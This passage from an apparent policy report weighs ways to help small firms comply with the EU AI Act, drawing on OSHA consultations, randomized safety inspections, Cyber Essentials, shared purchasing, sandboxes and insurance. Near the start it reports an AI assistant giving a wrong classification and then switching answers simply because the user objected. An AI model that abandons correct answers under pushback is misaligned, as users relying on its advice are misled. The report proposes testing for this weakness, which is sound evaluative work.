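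AI assistants have had little direct testing as compliance advisers. Tao and colleagues gave the same prompt to a customised version of ChatGPT running on two different models. GPT-4o wrongly classified the system as banned, while the newer GPT-5 correctly classified it as high-risk. In another conversation, the assistant wrongly called a system banned, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected.

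The assistant's second answer was correct, but the user only had to object to get it. If the agency's owner replies to correct advice with "surely that doesn't apply to a firm of 12", the assistant may give way again and be wrong.

OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these errors don't show how often current assistants fail. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that newer ones classify better, and invented citations in legal work have become rarer too. But some weaknesses don't depend only on the model's ability:

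- The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. An assistant that relies on older training data will give August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties instead of December 2027.
- A long conversation is hard to repeat or audit, whereas an owner can run through a questionnaire again when the facts change.
- The owner may paste in confidential documents without knowing how the supplier will store them. Online checkers can pose the same problem, and five of the 12 require users to register or give identifying details.
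- An owner without legal training can't easily notice a duty that the assistant has left out.

A current AI assistant is probably already more useful than a fixed questionnaire for explaining the rules and drafting documents, but a questionnaire's consistency is still an advantage for classification. Some products combine the two. AiActs, for example, says its *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool* uses fixed rules for its main report and keeps the language model's interpretation separate. A design like this still depends on the owner entering the right facts.

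The agency's owner can test an AI assistant in ten minutes by asking when the Article 26 duties start for CV-ranking software (2 December 2027), whether a private recruitment agency with 12 staff has to do the Article 27 assessment (normally no), and who has to make sure that a ready-made chatbot identifies itself as a machine (the provider). The owner should then object to each correct answer without giving a reason. If the assistant changes an answer, the owner should use it only for drafting and send legal questions to the Commission's service desk.

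It also helps to give the assistant the current text of the relevant article and ask it to cite the paragraph that supports each answer. The owner can then check that the paragraph exists and concerns deployers.

### What makes guidance useful

Useful guidance establishes the reader's role before listing duties. The UK questionnaire failed partly because it used the same questions for builders and buyers, and only four of the eight AI Act questionnaires produced reports that identified the user's role. The food packs avoid this problem by having a separate version for each kind of business.

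It also turns each duty into a task for a particular person. "Ensure appropriate human oversight" leaves readers to work out what to do, whereas they can start the same day on "Before opening the ranking, read ten CVs chosen at random and write down whom you would call". The UK cybersecurity research supports this, though it concerned a different subject.

Guidance should also have people record what they did. A diary entry about a specific case, such as a nurse whom the software ranked near the bottom, is harder to invent than a ticked box and more useful to an inspector. A café owner could still make up a whole week of entries on Sunday evening, so somebody from outside has to check the diary occasionally.

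An overall score is the feature most likely to give false reassurance. Two of the 12 checkers produce one, and it isn't always clear what it is based on. An owner who sees "85% compliant" may reasonably stop there, even if the missing 15% is all of Article 26. A guide is much safer to rely on if it gives no score, shows the date of the law it reflects and lists the duties it leaves out, although it is less satisfying to finish.

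Nobody seems to have tested whether guides, templates or checkers change what small AI deployers do. In a fairly simple trial, researchers could give 100 recruitment agencies a link to a checker and another 100 a diary with ready-made methods, then visit all of them six months later and read five vacancy files in each. The trial of letters to German website owners was much larger, and it measured what owners had fixed rather than their opinion of the letter.

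## Do advisers, basic certificates and shared purchasing help?

An adviser who visits the office can see when an owner has misunderstood a guide and explain the mistake, which the owner might otherwise never notice. Small firms can also get help from a basic certificate, a group of buyers with the same supplier, a regulator or an insurer. The best evidence on whether such help works comes from workplace safety.

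### Free visits without fines

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, has offered free consultations to small and medium-sized firms since 1975. State agencies and universities employ the consultants, who work separately from OSHA's inspectors. According to OSHA (2023), an employer asks for a visit, and the consultant looks for hazards, reviews the safety programme and discusses the findings. The service is confidential and leads to no fines, but the employer must agree to correct serious hazards by a set date. If the employer fails to correct them, the consultant must tell the inspectors.

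The programme reached an average of 22,970 workplaces a year between 2012 and 2022, excluding three unusual years, and 55% of them had 25 or fewer staff. Consultants find about twice as many hazards as inspectors, partly because they need less evidence to call a hazard serious and partly because employers are more open with somebody who can't fine them.

OSHA estimates that its consultation visits are worth between $592 million and $1.7 billion a year, but it did not measure their effect. For its preferred figure of $1.48 billion, it assumed that a visit cuts injuries by 25%, an estimate taken from firms that had introduced a full safety programme. One visit is unlikely to achieve as much. For the lowest figure, it assumed a 10% cut, based on studies of inspections. OSHA says no empirical study of its consultations existed, but its reference list includes a study from Washington State that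 covered both consultations and inspections.

Washington still publishes such comparisons. The table shows the change in the rate of injury claims in the year after a visit, averaged over five years, as reported in *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023* (Foley, 2025).

| Type of visit | Fixed sites, such as factories | Other sites, such as construction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2% | −3.1% |
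| Inspection | −21.8% | −6.8% |
| Voluntary consultation | −21.3% | +13.8% |

At fixed sites, consultations were followed by about the same improvement as inspections. But only 101 firms with consultations met the study's criteria in the latest year, and most had asked for the consultation. Some owners ask because they already care about safety, and others because they have just had a bad year, after which claims tend to fall anyway. Foley adjusted for each firm's size and earlier claims, which removes only part of this bias. At other sites, claims rose after consultations, and he doesn't know why. He notes that the numbers are small and that some consultations cover one narrow issue or involve no site visit.

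### Inspections chosen by lottery

California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, which let researchers avoid this problem. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, summarised for Congress the study he had published in *Science* with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. They compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. The firms had an average of about 34 employees, and all had at least ten.

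Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and their injury costs fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The estimated effects on growth were also close to zero. Employment rose by 2.7% relative to the comparison firms, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5% to +5.8%, so any job losses were probably small. The sales estimate of +0.2% was less precise, with an interval from −8.4% to +8.8%, so a fairly large fall is possible.

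The study was not quite a randomised trial because the researchers knew which firms the regulator had drawn but not which others had been in the draw. They had to find comparison firms by matching, so the US Department of Labor's review rates the study's causal evidence as moderate. The review also notes that inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited.

The same team later studied OSHA's random selection of dangerous workplaces for inspection across the country, using a sample of 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, reports 3% fewer serious injuries at the selected workplaces over four years. Among those that inspectors visited, the fall was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold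 for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The researchers again found no significant effect on sales, jobs or survival.

An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent about $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented. That is good value given that OSHA puts the average workers' compensation cost of an injury at $35,603, though the calculation leaves out what employers spent on repairs. The larger study's estimate of the effect is less than half the Californian one and probably more reliable. However, the workplaces it covered were very different from a 12-person office. If the 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection were 4% of the total, these workplaces averaged about 20 serious injuries each in four years.

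Both studies tested enforcement, and Levine says his results don't cover consultations. In Washington, claims at fixed sites fell by 24.7% after inspections that led to a citation and by 15.5% after those that didn't. The cited firms may have had more to fix, but the gap could also mean that advice works better when somebody can enforce it.

### An adviser at the recruitment agency

An AI adviser could spend half a day at the agency. She would open five recent vacancy files, ask a consultant to show how he ranked the candidates, check which accounts staff use for the general assistant, and leave a list of fixes with dates. She could see at once that nobody opens the CVs ranked below the top 20.

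An AI adviser would have a harder job than a safety consultant, who can see that a saw has no guard. Bias in a CV-screening tool isn't visible in one office, and a wrongly rejected candidate doesn't file an insurance claim. But an adviser who visited 50 recruitment agencies using the same tool could notice that they all had the same problem and report it to the supplier.

An evaluation of advisers' visits should use a measure that the visit itself doesn't change. Levine's team used insurance claims instead of employers' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, and recorded injuries then rise even if the workplace is no more dangerous. An agency that starts a proper incident list after a visit would likewise appear to get worse. One suitable measure is how many good candidates an outsider finds among randomly chosen rejected CVs.

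### Five controls and a certificate

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations of any size against common attacks from the internet. A certificate requires five technical controls:

- firewalls
- secure settings on computers and network devices
- limits on who can use which accounts
- protection against malicious software
- prompt security updates.

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, the organisation answers an online questionnaire, a board member signs it and an assessor reviews it. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's computers. Both certificates last a year.

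The Cyber Essentials Plus assessment can find problems that the questionnaire misses. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the official evaluation, describes Marl International, a medium-sized maker of LED lighting. Its IT manager thought the company already met about 90% of the requirements, then learned from the Plus assessment that some things "weren't quite right". Kirbys, a small law firm in Harrogate, found the process straightforward but needed its outside IT company to explain some of the technical language.

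Cyber Essentials sets the same five controls for every organisation, unlike a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. This means a simple certificate can be useful even to an organisation that already has a more demanding one. Of 53 surveyed organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five controls.

### What the evaluation measured

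Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Among the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 69% thought the scheme had made them more competitive.

The survey didn't measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer attacks, because many organisations have never noticed one and others won't discuss it. Confidence is a poor substitute measure, because organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their security as those that had, which Pye Tait attributes to overconfidence. The two samples may also differ in other ways. Certifiers passed the survey link to their own customers, so nobody knows the response rate among them, and only 6% of the uncertified organisations that the researchers phoned took part.

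The strongest technical evidence is a 2015 analysis of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet, which found that the five controls mitigated 99% of them. That result applies to networks where the controls are working properly, and it doesn't show how often small firms keep them working.

The government often cites insurance claims data in support of Cyber Essentials. Pye Tait cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister put the difference at 92% and said this proved the scheme worked. A 2026 campaign also used the 92% figure (*Government urges businesses to adopt Cyber Essentials*, 2026).

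Comparing holders of the same policy removes differences in insurance cover, but not other differences between firms. An owner who volunteers for a security certificate probably also trains staff and makes backups. DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows medium and large businesses and high-income charities, found that those harmed by an incident were more likely to improve their adherence to all five controls afterwards. If past victims are still more exposed than average, they could bias the comparison the other way by making the certified group look worse. Selection alone can't easily explain a gap of 92%, but the certificate's own effect is probably smaller than that.

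A trial could settle this by offering free certification to firms chosen at random. If 2% of uncertified firms make a claim each year, the formula used earlier for bias tests gives a sample of about 490 firms in each group to detect a 92% reduction in claims, and about 2,300 to detect a 50% reduction. Both numbers are far below the number of certificates Britain issues each month.

### Who gets certified

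CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) divides the 46,245 certificates issued in the year to June 2026 by the number of private businesses in each size group.

| Size of business | Certificates per 100 businesses, year to June 2026 | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 staff | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 to 49 staff | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 50 to 249 staff | 23.8 | 20.2 |
| 250 staff or more | 51.6 | 45.6 |

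The certificate is simple, yet large firms are about 36 times as likely to have one as the smallest. Cost is one reason. In Pye Tait's earlier survey, the average total cost, including the work of meeting the controls, was £1,894 for firms with fewer than ten staff and £4,741 for those with 10 to 49. Another reason is that few firms have heard of the scheme. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 17% of businesses recognised its name when asked.

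Customer demand is a major reason organisations get certified. The most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35% of Pye Tait's respondents, was that a government contract required it. In CyberSmart's figures from certificate applications, a third party had required about 29% of certificates, and another 40% were meant to give customers confidence. About 85% to 90% of certified organisations renew.

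Surveys can overstate how many firms hold a certificate. In autumn 2025, 12% of small businesses told DSIT's surveyors that they held one, but certificate counts for that year put the share at 6.7% at most. Some owners may have confused having the controls with having the certificate, and the survey has a margin of error. Any survey that asks small firms whether they comply with the AI Act will have the same weakness.

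Singapore and Canada have tried similar schemes. Singapore's Data Protection Essentials, launched in 2022, gives small and medium-sized firms a package of basic privacy and security measures, with help from approved companies. If a participating firm later loses data, the regulator may count this participation in its favour, which gives owners a reason to join that Cyber Essentials lacks. Canada's CyberSecure Canada, which began in 2019 for organisations with fewer than 500 staff, has had little uptake. Unlike Britain, Canada did not broadly require the certificate for contracts when the scheme started.

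### What a basic AI certificate could contain

No government seems to offer small AI deployers anything like Cyber Essentials. Britain came closest with a self-assessment tool that DSIT decided not to publish. Such a scheme could fill a gap, since DSIT's breaches survey found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, but only 24% of those had any cybersecurity practices for its risks.

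A certificate for firms like the recruitment agency could have five controls of its own.

| Control | What the owner declares | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Staff use only the tools and accounts on the list | Browsers on three computers |
| Safe settings | Suppliers don't train on the firm's data, and logs last six months | The settings pages |
| Narrow permissions | AI agents have their own accounts | Whether the agent's account can delete a test record |
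| Checks after updates | Someone reruns the 20 invented CVs each month | The last two sets of scores |
| Human review | Consultants read ten random CVs before they open the ranking | Five vacancy files |

The first four have fairly clear answers, as the cybersecurity controls do. Human review matters most to candidates and is the easiest to fake, so a self-assessed certificate would be weakest on that point. The controls would also have to vary with the use, since a shop with a chatbot does not rank people. A certificate for each common use, such as hiring, would be more practical than one for AI in general.

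### Buying together

Small organisations that can't negotiate alone with a software supplier can use shared documents. In late 2023 the city of San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition for public bodies that buy AI, and by 2025 more than 800 agencies had joined. The coalition publishes a standard agreement that buyers can attach to their contracts. It also publishes a fact sheet where vendors describe a system's purpose, training data and performance, among other things, so a town with no AI specialist can ask the same questions as a large city.

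The Student Data Privacy Consortium wrote a national agreement for US school districts on how suppliers may use pupils' data. When a district and a supplier sign it, the supplier can also sign an attached offer of the same privacy terms to other districts in the state. Those districts can accept by signing the offer, without negotiating their own terms.

The savings can be large. Suppose negotiating privacy terms takes 20 hours and accepting an existing offer takes one. If one district negotiates terms for a reading app and 99 others accept them, the 100 districts spend 119 hours in total instead of 2,000. The supplier also saves time, so it might agree.

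The documented results of shared purchasing are mostly counts of members and signed agreements. There seems to be no evaluation of whether members get better terms or have fewer incidents than similar organisations that haven't joined. Good terms also can't prevent every failure. In December 2024 an intruder copied pupils' records from many school districts through PowerSchool, a widely used supplier.

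Shared purchasing should carry over to AI better than advisers or certificates, because the information that deployers need from a supplier is largely the same for every customer. A trade association of recruitment agencies could send each supplier of CV tools one questionnaire and publish the answers. But private firms are in a weaker position than cities and school districts, which don't compete with one another and which suppliers expect to bring their own contracts. A supplier that sells €200 subscriptions on standard terms may refuse to sign anything. The agencies would also have to avoid sharing prices or business plans, since competition law limits what rivals can tell each other.

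### Why sandboxes suit builders

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox for new financial products in 2016. It accepted 24 of 69 applicants to its first round and later reported that about 90% of the firms that completed a test continued towards a wider launch. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than firms that had not yet entered.

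These results apply to firms that build products. The studies measured funding and product launches, not whether customers were safer, and the regulator chose firms it thought were ready. The agency has no product to launch, and it wants to know by Friday whether it can use a tool already on sale. A test that lasts several months and has a few dozen places can't help many firms like it. The AI Act's sandboxes are also mainly for providers, although a provider may apply together with a deployer. A clinic could usefully join its supplier in testing a new scan-reading tool, because the supplier would learn how a small clinic works in practice.

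Innovation hubs are closer to what a deployer needs. The EU funds more than 200 European Digital Innovation Hubs, where small firms can get advice and try a technology before they buy it. The hubs use a questionnaire to track how digital each firm has become, but it doesn't show whether the firm uses AI lawfully. A hub could add an hour of advice on a deployer's duties to each trial of an AI tool, when the owner is already asking questions and hasn't yet signed a contract.

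### What insurers ask and exclude

Insurers have often responded to AI by limiting what they cover, though they could in theory do some of the regulator's work by charging careful firms less. Verisk, which drafts forms for the insurance industry, has published standard wording that US insurers have been able to add to general liability policies since January 2026 to exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drawn up a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began selling AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's insurers in 2025. These products mostly suit companies that build AI or use it on a large scale.

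The agency therefore has to read its existing policies. If a client sues because the general assistant invented a candidate's qualification, the professional liability policy may cover the claim, exclude it or not mention AI. Before renewal, the owner should ask the broker in writing which of these applies. An insurer that offers cover may ask which tools the firm uses, for what decisions, and who checks the output. The agency could answer most of these questions from its inventory and vacancy files.

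Experience with cybersecurity suggests that insurers won't push many small firms to improve. In DSIT's breaches survey, 55% of small businesses had some form of cyber insurance. But in CyberSmart's data, insurers required about 2% of the Cyber Essentials certificates issued in the latest four quarters, while commercial and government contracts together required 24%. Insurers also need years of claims data to work out who deserves a discount, and there are few AI claims from small deployers so far.

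### The cost of reaching one organisation

The figures that exist cover different things, so they are only a rough guide.

| Form of help | Cost per organisation | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA consultation | About $3,000 | Mostly the federal government |
| OSHA inspection in the lottery | About $3,400 | The federal government |
| Cyber Essentials, under 10 staff | £1,894 on average | The firm |
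| Cyber Essentials, 10 to 49 staff | £4,741 on average | The firm |

The consultation figure is the $60.5 million requested for fiscal 2026 divided by 19,869 planned visits, both from the National Law Review, and excludes what states add. Unlike the price of a visit, the price of Cyber Essentials includes repairs. Comparable figures for shared contracts, sandboxes and insurance don't seem to exist, though accepting an existing offer must take one more district close to an hour of somebody's time.

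An advisory visit costs far more than a letter. In the German trial with website owners, messages raised the share who fixed the fault by about 47 percentage points. If a letter costs €5 to prepare and send, each additional repair costs about €11. At €3,000 a visit, advising 10,000 recruitment agencies once would cost €30 million. Visits are therefore better reserved for issues a letter can't address, such as human oversight, and for firms that assess many people.

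If more firms ask for visits than an authority can fund, it could choose among them by lottery. This would be fair to applicants, and comparing the firms chosen with the rest would avoid the bias that weakens the Washington figures, because all of them had asked for help.
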